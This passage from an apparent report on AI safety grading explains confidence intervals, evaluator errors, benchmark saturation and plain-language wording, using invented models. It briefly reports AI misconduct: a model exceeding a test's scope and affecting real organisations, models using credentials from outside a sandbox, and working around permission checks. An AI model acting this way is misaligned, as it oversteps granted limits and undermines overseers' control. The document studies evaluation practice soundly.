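The effect on behaviour is less clear than the effect on beliefs. In the first experiment, the "low" label made people less willing to wear eye protection than the "high" label did (d = 0.18). The second experiment found no significant difference, and neither measured what people actually did. The labels also gave no reason for the rating, and people might react differently to evidence rated low because the studies were small than to evidence rated low because they were badly designed.

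### Star ratings and review counts

Online shops do show how much evidence there is, usually by printing the number of reviews beside the average rating. Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein found in *Navigating by the stars* (2016) that shoppers relied heavily on the average when judging quality, and relied on it just as much when there were too few ratings to make it informative.

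People trusted the averages too much. De Langhe and his colleagues analysed 1,272 products in 120 categories and found that user ratings agreed poorly with scores from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. Many averages came from too few ratings, and the averages did not predict resale prices. More expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their *Consumer Reports* scores would explain.

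Other experiments found that shoppers pay too much attention to the number of reviews. *The Love of Large Numbers* (Powell, Yu and colleagues, 2017) compared people's choices with a statistical model's. People sometimes preferred the product with more reviews even when, according to the model, the other was probably better. The product with more reviews can be the worse choice when both have the same low average. A product with two stars from 500 buyers is almost certainly bad, while one with two stars from five buyers may have a low average only by chance, so the second is the better bet.

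Powell told Stanford News (2017) that people seem to take popularity as a good sign. The researchers also examined 15 million Amazon reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's rating and its number of reviews. Powell concluded that shoppers can learn nothing from the number of reviews. But if ratings are a poor guide to quality, as de Langhe and his colleagues argue, then this finding is little evidence about whether popular products are better.

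People may be most drawn to popular options when they feel uncertain. Tan, Basu and Savani (2023) exposed some participants to highly variable rainfall graphs, temperature graphs or dice rolls. These participants were more likely than others to choose a popular option with a lower rating over a less popular one with a higher rating. Getting the popular option also made them less anxious. AI products change every few months, so buyers may well be similarly drawn to a popular chatbot, whatever its grade.

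Some shoppers ignored the number of reviews and others treated it as a point in the product's favour, but neither group used it to judge how reliable the average rating was. *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder) explains the preference for popular products with a coherence model, in which people combine the cues into one overall impression. If that is what people do, a large number beside a rating may make the product itself look better.

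An issuer that printed "12,000 prompts" beside a grade could run into both problems. Some readers would ignore the number. Others might prefer a chatbot graded "Poor" on 12,000 prompts to one graded "Poor" on 100, although the larger test makes it more certain that the first deserves its grade. This second mistake may be rarer with AI grades than with products, because a large number of prompts, unlike a large number of reviews, doesn't mean that many people bought something, only that somebody tested it thoroughly.

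### How far the findings apply to AI grades

None of these experiments used AI grades, so applying them to AI requires some guesswork. The finding about unmarked evidence seems the most likely to apply to AI grades. Like the unmarked infographic, an AILuminate results table presents a short claim without rating the evidence for it. The table also omits the score, so its readers have even less information than people who saw that eye protection cut the risk from 16% to 5.5%.

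Prior opinions could weaken the effect. Schneider and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which few people had firm views, but many people already like or distrust AI companies. A parent who thinks chatbots are dangerous may not believe a "Very Good" even if the evidence is strong, while an enthusiast may believe it without any evidence. The source of the grade could matter too. A reader who knows that Anthropic rated its own model "low" risk has a reason to doubt the rating that the infographic's readers did not have, though many readers will see only the word "low".

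We also don't know whether people assume that a bad grade rests on good evidence. The infographic recommended a cheap and harmless precaution, so people risked little by believing it. Someone who uses and likes a chatbot has a motive to question an F, and may ask how many prompts the testers used, but might never ask that about an A. If so, people would accept good grades more readily than bad ones when the evidence isn't shown. That would be bad for safety, because a good grade needs more testing to justify it.

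The coin experiments support a warning about test results, such as a perfect score on a handful of prompts, but they are harder to apply to a letter grade, which hides both how extreme the result was and how much testing produced it. Readers may still treat an A as an extreme result and be surer of it than of a B, even if the B came from a much larger test. Griffin and Tversky's hypothesis predicts this, but the coin experiments can't show how strong the effect would be for grades.

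Professional readers would probably do somewhat better than the general public. In the Durham experiment, students of quantitative subjects were less swayed by extreme results than other students, but every group showed the bias. In Schneider and colleagues' first experiment, people who were good with numbers reacted more strongly to the difference between "high" and "low" quality evidence. A security chief may therefore get more out of an evidence rating than a parent, who may need a plainer explanation of what the rating means.

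## Sample size and scoring errors

Readers can't judge how much evidence supports a grade unless the issuer works it out and prints it, and even then they judge it poorly. For a test score, the calculation is simple. Suppose a testing body gives an invented chat model called Larch 12,000 hazardous prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. An automatic evaluator flags 12 of the answers as violations, none of them to prompts about self-harm. Larch's score is therefore 0.1%, which only just earns the top grade under AILuminate's rules.

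### The range around 12 in 12,000

Larch's true violation rate is the share of its answers that would break the rules if the testers kept drawing prompts of the same kind forever. They drew 12,000 prompts, and another 12,000 might easily have produced 9 violations or 15.

When violations are rare, their number varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of roughly its square root, or about 3.5 for 12 violations. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way, from 5 to 19 violations, or 0.04% to 0.16% of the prompts.

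This shortcut is slightly off for small counts, because chance can push them further up than down. The exact method calculates how low or high the true rate could be before Larch's 12 violations would be surprising. Larch would have 12 or more violations only 2.5% of the time if it averaged 6.2 per 12,000 prompts, and 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it averaged just under 21. Those averages are the ends of the 95% interval, about 0.05% to 0.17%.

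The threshold for the top grade, 0.1%, is inside that interval, so the test can't show whether Larch's true rate is above or below it. A model with a true rate of 0.12% would still get the top grade about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.08% would miss it about one time in six. The whole interval would have been below 0.1% only if Larch had committed five violations or fewer.

Adding prompts narrows an interval slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many. If Larch had 48 violations in 48,000 prompts, its interval would run from 0.07% to 0.13%, which still includes the threshold. When a model is this close to a boundary, the issuer would do better to print the interval or call the grade borderline than to keep adding prompts.

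Few people who test language models report error bars, although the methods for calculating them are old. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a small software library for this, reports that the field has largely treated test results as exact measurements. The paper credits Miller (2024) with deriving the statistics that language model tests need, and notes that every routine in the library is decades old. The library supplies the convenient package that was missing. It takes the table of results that testing software already produces and returns an interval.

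Reporting standards have started to require intervals too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a confidence interval or standard error in its minimum requirements. Developers must also state the confidence level, since a 95% interval is wider than an 80% one. For full credit, they must report how many times they ran the test.

### No violations in 1,000 self-harm tests

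Larch's best-looking result is on self-harm, where it had no failures in 1,000 prompts. The square root of zero is zero, so the shortcut would give an interval with no width. That can't be right, because 1,000 prompts could easily miss a rare failure.

Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a model's true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

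For Larch, 3/1,000 is 0.3%. A model that gives a dangerous answer to 3 in every 1,000 requests about self-harm would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result, and one that does so for 1 in 1,000 would have a 37% chance. (The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 0.37%.)

Supporting a claim of "0.1% or less" takes about 3,000 tests with no violations, three times as many as Larch had. With one violation, it takes about 4,700 tests, and with two, about 6,300. AILuminate grades each hazard on 1,000 prompts by the same thresholds as the overall result, so a model with a true violation rate of 0.2% on self-harm prompts, twice the limit for "Excellent", would still have a 41% chance of being graded "Excellent" on that hazard.

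The zero also doesn't show that Larch is safer on self-harm than on other subjects. If 12 violations fell at random across twelve equal hazards, about four of the hazards would have none. A perfect record on self-harm that a company advertised might therefore be due only to chance.

### When 1,000 prompts count for fewer

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and test prompts are often related. Writing thousands of prompts from scratch is expensive, so prompt writers start from a seed, such as a request for advice on hiding self-harm from a parent, and vary the wording or the cover story. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a seed, as long as they weren't essentially the same prompt. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so the tester learns less from ten variants than from ten unrelated prompts.

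The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. If every seed has m variants, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of prompts and r is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed. A correlation of 0 means that the variants fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they all pass or all fail together. Suppose the 1,000 self-harm prompts came from 100 seeds with ten variants each.

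| Correlation between variants | Effective sample size | Violation rate still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.65% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.00% |

Even a weak correlation between results on prompts from the same seed nearly halves the effective sample size. The testers can't estimate this correlation from Larch's results, because Larch had no violations. They would have to estimate it from models that failed some of the prompts. At the least, they can publish the number of seeds beside the number of prompts, so that readers know how small the effective sample could be. MLCommons should be able to do this, since it required suppliers who generated prompts from a seed to hand over their templates.

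Chatbots also vary their answers to the same prompt, because the software picks words partly at random. Suppose Larch gives a dangerous answer to one prompt one time in twenty. A single run would miss the problem 95% of the time, while ten runs would have a 40% chance of catching it. Running 1,000 prompts ten times each is still less informative than running 10,000 different prompts, because the repeats only measure how reliably Larch handles those 1,000 requests. The formula for effective sample size also applies here, with runs in place of variants.

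A single run can be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

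Small changes to the prompt can affect results as much as chance does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example in which one result was far from the rest because the tester had framed the question slightly more academically. The example's conclusion is that the model can sometimes answer at an expert's level, but not reliably. An average would have hidden the occasional expert-level answers, which may be what matters for a dangerous ability.

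### Errors by the automatic evaluator

So far, the calculations have assumed that all 12 flagged answers were real violations and that the evaluator missed none. An evaluator can make both mistakes. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of real violations that it passes. The score then follows from

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

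If Larch's true violation rate were zero, an evaluator with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still flag about 12 of its 12,000 harmless answers, the same score Larch got. If the evaluator instead raised no false alarms but missed half of all violations, Larch's true rate would be 0.2%. Both rates lie outside the 95% interval, which doesn't account for scoring errors.

Testers who know the error rates can turn the formula round:

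true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 20%, Larch's true rate would be about 0.06%. But the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which for a model as safe as Larch would have to be known to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. By the rule of three, just showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

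An easier way to deal with false alarms is to have people read all 12 flagged answers and throw out the harmless ones. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the 11,988 answers that the evaluator passed. If people reread 1,000 of these at random and find no violations, up to 0.3% of the passed answers, or about 36, could still be violations. Larch might then have 48 violations instead of 12, a rate of 0.4%. To show that the evaluator missed no more than 12, people would have to read about 3,000 passed answers without finding a violation. An issuer that says "humans checked a sample" should therefore give the size of the sample.

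Real error rates can be much higher than in these examples. MLCommons reports that the evaluator for draft version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark had a miss rate of 17.1% and a false-alarm rate of 29.7%. These rates may not apply to Larch, because an evaluator's accuracy depends on what it is marking. A half-compliant answer to a jailbreak is harder to classify than a flat refusal.

Errors on that scale also distort comparisons, because each extra percentage point of real violations adds only about half a point to the score. By the formula, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 10% would score 35%, and one with a true rate of 20% would score 40%. The second chatbot commits violations twice as often, but a reader would think the two were nearly equal.

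The jailbreak test's main finding, that attacks lowered the safety scores of 39 text models by an average of 19.81 points, may therefore be an underestimate. If the evaluator made errors equally often with and without jailbreaks, the real fall would be about 37 points. If it raised more false alarms on jailbroken answers, which seems plausible, the extra false alarms would account for part of the measured fall. MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", and it published the results without naming the models.

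### Telling 3.1% from 3.3%

Buyers usually want to compare products, which takes more evidence than measuring one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. A buyer might conclude that Mythos 5.2 behaves slightly better than Opus 5.5.

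A standard formula gives the number of scenarios that each model would need for that conclusion:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. With rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, n is about 120,000 scenarios for each model. With rates of 3.1% and 39%, it is fewer than 20. The improvement over Mythos 5 is therefore convincing even if the test was small, but the difference from Opus 5.5 would be convincing only if the test was enormous.

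If both models faced the same number of scenarios, there must have been at least 359 to produce 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With exactly 359, the models would have misbehaved in 11 and 12 scenarios, a difference of one. With 1,000 scenarios each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, more than seven times the difference itself. With 10,000 each, it would still be about 0.5 points.

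Testers need fewer scenarios if they give both models the same ones and compare the results scenario by scenario. Scenarios in which both models behave well, or both behave badly, then cancel out. If the two models differed in only 0.6% of scenarios, about 12,000 would be enough. This is a good reason to publish results for each scenario, or at least the number in which the models behaved differently.

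Published rankings often contain differences that may be due to chance. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A buyer who chose the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models would often have relied on such a gap.

A few words can prevent this mistake. In the summary of its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". Any reader can follow that, though printing the margin beside it would be even better. The phrase means that the test was too small to tell the two models apart, not that they are equally good.

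### Putting the numbers into words

Most people who read a grade will never calculate an interval, so someone has to put the result into a sentence. Issuers who write that violations are "rare" instead of giving a number risk being misunderstood. *How to communicate uncertainty* (Vicol, 2020), a research review for the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a British experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers told 120 heart patients about side effects, using either the words that EU rules prescribe or percentages, and asked the patients how often they thought the effects occurred.

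| Official word | Actual frequency | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.04% | 18% | 2% |
| Common | 2.5% | 34% | 8% |

The patients greatly overestimated the risk when they saw words. Percentages reduced the error, but patients who read 0.04% still gave an average estimate fifty times too high. Some readers who see Larch's 0.1% will probably imagine several violations in every hundred answers, but giving them the number is still much safer than giving them the word.

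Defining the word elsewhere in the document only partly solves the problem. In another experiment that Vicol describes, 233 students at the University of Illinois read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. The students typically took the phrase to mean a probability between 65% and 75%. Those who had the panel's definitions in front of them came closer, but many of their answers still didn't match the definitions. An issuer that uses "low" for a range of rates should print the range next to the word.

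Words have another drawback when several sources repeat the same verdict. In seven studies with more than 6,700 participants, people who heard from several sources that something was "likely" tended to conclude that it was "very likely", even when the sources had no additional data. The effect was weaker with numbers. A buyer who reads that a model's risk is "low" on the developer's site, in a software directory and in a newspaper may conclude that it is very low, although all three are repeating one assessment.

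Adding "estimated" to a single figure is no substitute for a range either. Vicol concludes that readers don't take such a word to mean that other values are possible, and recommends stating the range explicitly. For Larch, an issuer could write "probably between 5 and 17 violations per 10,000 prompts". "Probably" is close enough for a label. Strictly, the 95% is how often the method produces a range that contains the true rate, not the probability that this particular range does, but few readers would benefit from that distinction.

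A fixed denominator also makes rates easier to compare. Many people have a poor sense of large numbers. In one American experiment, nearly half the participants placed a million halfway between a thousand and a billion. The psychologist David Landy found that people compared large quantities more easily when both were in the same unit, such as 980 million and 2,000 million. By the same logic, "1 in 1,000" for one chatbot and "7 in 12,000" for another would be harder to compare than "10 in 10,000" and "about 6 in 10,000".

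But a fixed denominator can mislead if it replaces the real count. Reporting 9 of 43 runs as "2,093 in 10,000", for example, suggests a much larger test. Percentages can also hide the size of a test. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain rare misbehaviour, such as working around permission checks, occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", without saying how many completions it monitored. That could mean 3 cases in 50,000 or 3,000 in 50 million. The issuer should give the actual count first, then the converted rate.

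For Larch, that could look like this:

| Vague wording | Wording that shows the evidence |
|---|---|
| Violations are rare. | We found 12 violations in 12,000 test prompts, or 10 in 10,000. The true rate is probably between 5 and 17 in 10,000. |
| Safe on self-harm. | We found no violations in 1,000 self-harm tests. A test of this size could miss a rate of up to 30 in 10,000. |
| Checked by AI and humans. | An AI system marked all 12,000 answers. People reread the 12 it flagged and 1,000 of the others. |

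The ranges in the table assume independent prompts and accurate marking, so an issuer should widen them if it knows its prompts are closely related. The wording also takes more effort to read than a single word. In the research that Vicol reviewed, 34 people from four countries compared summaries of medical evidence and preferred words with the numbers in a separate table. They found numbers within the text too complex and wanted more detail than words alone gave. An issuer could therefore put "few violations found" in the main text and the counts just below it.

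"No violations found in 1,000 tests" is a better claim than "safe" because it stays true even if Larch later fails. Some readers will still take it to mean "safe", so the sentence about what the test could miss has to follow directly. But a parent might misread "up to 30 in 10,000" in that sentence as the number of dangerous answers the testers found, and conclude that Larch is worse on self-harm than overall. The experiments with patients and students didn't test sentences about clean results, so an issuer should test this one on parents before printing it.

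## Tests that have become too easy to tell models apart

If Larch and its four closest rivals all had no violations in 1,000 self-harm tests, the test is saturated, and the result is no reason to prefer Larch. A parent who reads only Larch's result may still choose it for that reason. An interval around Larch's score wouldn't reveal the saturation, which depends on how the other models did.

Larch's clean record still shows that it usually refuses the kind of request in the test, but not how it would handle harder requests, where it might differ greatly from its rivals.

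### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a set of hard maths problems has stagnated if the top five models all score about 40% on it, and a better model may still score clearly higher.

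To measure saturation, the researchers look at how close together the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard are. They start with each score's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n_eff)

Here s is the score as a fraction, and n_eff is the effective sample size, which they set at the square root of the number of test questions. They then combine the standard errors of the best and fifth-best scores into one for the gap between them:

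standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index is

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores becomes large compared with the gap expected from chance. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

Suppose five invented chat models take a safety test with 10,000 prompts.

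| Model | Safe answers | Share of safe answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9,900 | 99.0% | 100 |
| Birch | 9,880 | 98.8% | 120 |
| Cedar | 9,870 | 98.7% | 130 |
| Elm | 9,850 | 98.5% | 150 |
| Fir | 9,840 | 98.4% | 160 |

The effective sample size is √10,000, or 100. That gives Alder's score a standard error of 1.0 percentage points and Fir's 1.3, which combine to 1.6 for the gap between the two scores. The gap is 0.6 points, so R is about 0.37 and the index is 0.87, which makes the test highly saturated by this measure.

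The verdict depends heavily on the square root. Akhtar and colleagues use it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. It is a compromise and doesn't estimate how closely related the questions are. 10,000 prompts would count as only 100 independent ones if they were something like 100 seeds with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a seed passed or failed together. If the prompts are in fact independent, R is about 3.7 and the index is practically zero. In that case Fir does break the rules about 60% more often than Alder, and a buyer who heard only that the test was saturated would miss the difference.

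Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions instead of its square root. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The index is therefore better for finding the most saturated tests than for counting how many are saturated.

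The index also can't distinguish a test that models have nearly maxed out from one where they have stopped improving, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A test on which five models all score around 40% would get a high index. An issuer who uses the index should print the scores with it.

### Which tests saturate

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or nearly half, had high or very high saturation. The researchers had chosen text-based tests that developers often report or other researchers often cite, on subjects such as reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. Most of these tests measure ability, so the share may be different for tests of safe behaviour.

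A broader comparison gives a much lower figure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped only four as saturated. They compared the best model with the median one, and the models ranged from tiny to very large. A test that can't separate the five best models may still separate a leading model from a small, cheap one, and many buyers are choosing between two such models. A label should therefore state which models the test fails to separate.

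In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend could be due to chance. Age had a more consistent effect when the researchers considered all the factors together. The sample may understate the effect of age, because developers probably stop reporting some tests once every model passes them.

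Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The finding on expert curation is more useful to test designers. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, though the groups differed enough in age to leave some doubt.

Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reveal even a fairly large benefit. The result is therefore little evidence against MLCommons' use of secret prompts. Secrecy can also stop developers from training for a test, even if the test still becomes too easy as models improve.

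### Saturated because the problem is solved

A saturated test is not necessarily a bad one. If every leading model refuses plain requests for nerve gas recipes, a test made of such requests will be saturated, which is the result its designers wanted. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation on a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task.

Such a test is still useful as a minimum standard, so an issuer could replace the test's letter grades with a pass or a fail. A new model that failed would stand out, and nobody would choose between Alder and Birch because of 20 answers in 10,000. This would also avoid a weakness of grading against a reference system, as AILuminate does for most of its grades. When violations are very rare, a few of them can double the ratio between two models without affecting users much.

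A perfect score is less reassuring if the test has become easy for some reason other than models mastering the task, such as developers training them on similar prompts. The score alone doesn't show which happened, so testers need new prompts of the same difficulty. A model that has mastered the task will do about as well on those.

### When the test measures a dangerous ability

A high score on a test of safe behaviour is good news, even if it is vague. But developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score on such a test supports the argument that the model is too weak to do the harm, so it matters less whether its safeguards work. Developers can't make that argument about a model that reaches the test's maximum score. The model may still be unable to cause harm in practice, because real attacks can require skills that the test left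 out, but the test gives no reason to think so.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 with its saturated tests of influence campaigns and automated AI research. Once a developer can't point to low scores, it has to base a "low" rating on something else, such as safeguards, monitoring or staff's experience of using the model. Readers need to know which, because a model kept harmless only by its safeguards stops being harmless when somebody gets round them, unlike a model that is too weak to do harm.

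METR's measurements show how a test of ability becomes unreliable near the top of its range. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They matter for safety because a model that can do long technical projects alone might speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise.

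In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. By March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how reliable that estimate was. The task set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the 95% interval often extended to half or double the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours.

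In one of METR's checks, an analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a single curve to success rates on tasks of all lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which that curve drops to 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Plenty of hard tasks would constrain the curve at longer lengths, but when a model succeeds at almost every task in the test, there are too few hard ones to do this, and the estimate depends more on the analyst's choices.

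In May, METR added the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite" to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its chart. Few issuers of safety grades print anything as clear. Readers can understand the notice without knowing statistics, and it appears next to the numbers it applies to.

METR released a harder test in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving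 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Models still have plenty of room to improve on these open-ended tasks, but people have to mark them, and human judgments are harder to turn into a trend than automatic scores. Longer tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before anyone tests a model. Some developers will therefore have to rely on saturated tests for a while, and they should say so on their labels.

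A plateau below 100% can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. If a test of a dangerous ability had the same fault, scores would stop rising at, say, 80%, and a developer might think the models had reached their limit when the remaining questions were broken.

### What happened when fridges all got an A

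Energy labels also became crowded at the top. The European Union introduced classes from A to G in 1995 and added A+, A++ and A+++ as appliances improved. Boening (2024) describes the extra classes as a "temporary" fix. After 2014, shops could no longer sell new fridges rated below A+, so the worst grade a buyer would find was A+, which was printed in green.

The EU began returning its energy labels to a plain A to G scale in March 2021 to make them easier to understand, according to the European Commission's *Improved EU energy label* (2021). A fridge that had been A+++ might now be a B, C or D. The EU left class A empty at first, which gave manufacturers room to improve, as The Conversation's *Why are the European energy labels changing again* explains. *The New Energy Label* (2017), a factsheet from the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, states that both A and B should start empty for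 products that were changing quickly, such as televisions. Crowding in the top classes would trigger another rescaling.

Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, tested the change before it happened. In 2018, they asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine their fridge had broken down and to choose between two new ones. Each person made six such choices. The fridges differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old label, another saw the new label, and a third saw both. The researchers estimated from these choices how much more people would pay for the most efficient fridge than for the least efficient, and what share would buy the most efficient one at typical prices.

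| Label shown | Most and least efficient classes | Extra people would pay for the most efficient | Estimated share buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | A+++ and A+ | €331 | 37% |
| New | B and G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | A+++/B and A+/G | €331 | 37% |

The new label made the most efficient fridge considerably more attractive, even though its grade had dropped to a B. That is somewhat encouraging for issuers of AI grades who worry that companies will object to an empty top class. Showing the old and new labels together removed the whole benefit. Faure and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the information because it was inconsistent.

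The experiment can't show which feature of the new label mattered, because the gap between the best and worst fridges grew from two classes to five and the label color for the worst ones also changed from green to red. The choices were hypothetical, although people who planned to replace their fridge within three years answered much like everyone else. The larger effect isn't necessarily more accurate, since the fridges used the same amount of electricity under both labels and the experiment doesn't show whether €331 or €564 was closer to what the savings were worth.

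This last problem is more serious for AI. The EU could divide fridges into more classes because their electricity use really differed and engineers could measure it. If an issuer gave Alder an A and Fir an E for scores of 99.0% and 98.4%, it would encourage buyers to pay for a difference that might be due to chance. Assigning new letters to scores from a saturated test makes the grades look more informative but adds no evidence, so the issuer needs a harder test first.

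### Crash-test stars with a date

Crash-test programmes make their tests harder over time. Euro NCAP, which rates cars in Europe, ties each star rating to the year of the test. It gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The car's design was largely the same, but the standard had risen and other cars had improved. ANCAP, the programme for Australia and New Zealand, marks each rating with a year and lets it expire after six years.

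A date on a rating helps only readers who know how quickly the tests change. Someone comparing a five-star car from 2005 with a four-star car from 2017 has to know that the newer car may be much safer. An expiry notice requires less knowledge because it tells readers to stop relying on the rating.

Six years would be far too long for an AI grade. METR published its updated task set at the end of January 2026 and had to warn readers about it in early May. Even a fixed six-month period might be too long for one test and needlessly short for another. The issuer would do better to decide in advance how much crowding ends a grade's validity, as the EU did for its energy classes. Akhtar and colleagues likewise recommend that designers creating a benchmark also set rules for revising or retiring it.

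### What a label could add

For Alder, an issuer has several options.

| Addition | Example | Tried in the fridge experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | "Tested in March 2026." | No |
| Other models' results | "The five leading models scored from 98.4% to 99.0%." | No |
| Expiry | "This grade expired in November 2026 because most leading models now get the top mark." | No |
| Plain warning | "This test no longer separates leading models." | No |
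| Grade from a new scale | "B on the new scale." | Yes, with a clear benefit |
| Old and new grades together | "A on the old scale, B on the new one." | Yes, with no benefit over the old label |

The range of other models' scores is probably the best addition for a buyer comparing products, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing it. It shows how little separates Alder from its rivals, and it stays correct even if experts disagree about whether the test is saturated. It may not help a parent who has never seen such scores and can't tell whether 0.6 points is a lot.

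The plain warning is easier to read but could backfire. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, people trusted information less when the quality of its evidence was marked "low". Alder's safe answers do help show that it meets the standard, though they show nothing more. A parent might read "no longer separates leading models" as a similar mark and conclude that those answers don't count at all. "Alder passed this test, and so did the other four leading models" gives the same information with less risk of that mistake.

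An issuer that moves to a harder test should show the new grade on its own and keep the old one in an archive. Researchers who follow trends need both grades, but the fridge experiment suggests that ordinary buyers may ignore the new grade if the old one appears beside it.

Tests of dangerous abilities need different wording. "Top score" sounds like praise, and if a row of letter grades mixed safe behaviour with hacking ability, some buyers would choose the more dangerous model. For these tests, the issuer could write: "Alder solved nearly every task in this hacking test. Its real ability may be greater than the test can measure, so the low risk rating depends on its safeguards."

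## What the tests did not cover or did not measure

A harder test would separate Alder from its rivals only on the kinds of request it included. Testers leave out much of what a chatbot does in ordinary use, and some tests don't measure what they are named for. A grade doesn't show either problem, and experiments suggest that readers rarely notice such omissions on their own.

### Six kinds of coverage gap

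Some hazards are missing from the tests because nobody has a good way to measure them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the benchmarks behind its grades for current harms miss problems such as AI-associated psychosis, the erosion of users' independent thinking and effects on schools, so it expects to understate the true harm.

Testing only in English leaves another gap. Stanford HAI reports that a model developed for Arabic outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of Arabic tests. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. These tests measured ability, so they don't show that safeguards weaken in the same way, but they make it risky to assume that a safety grade based on English tests holds in other languages or dialects.

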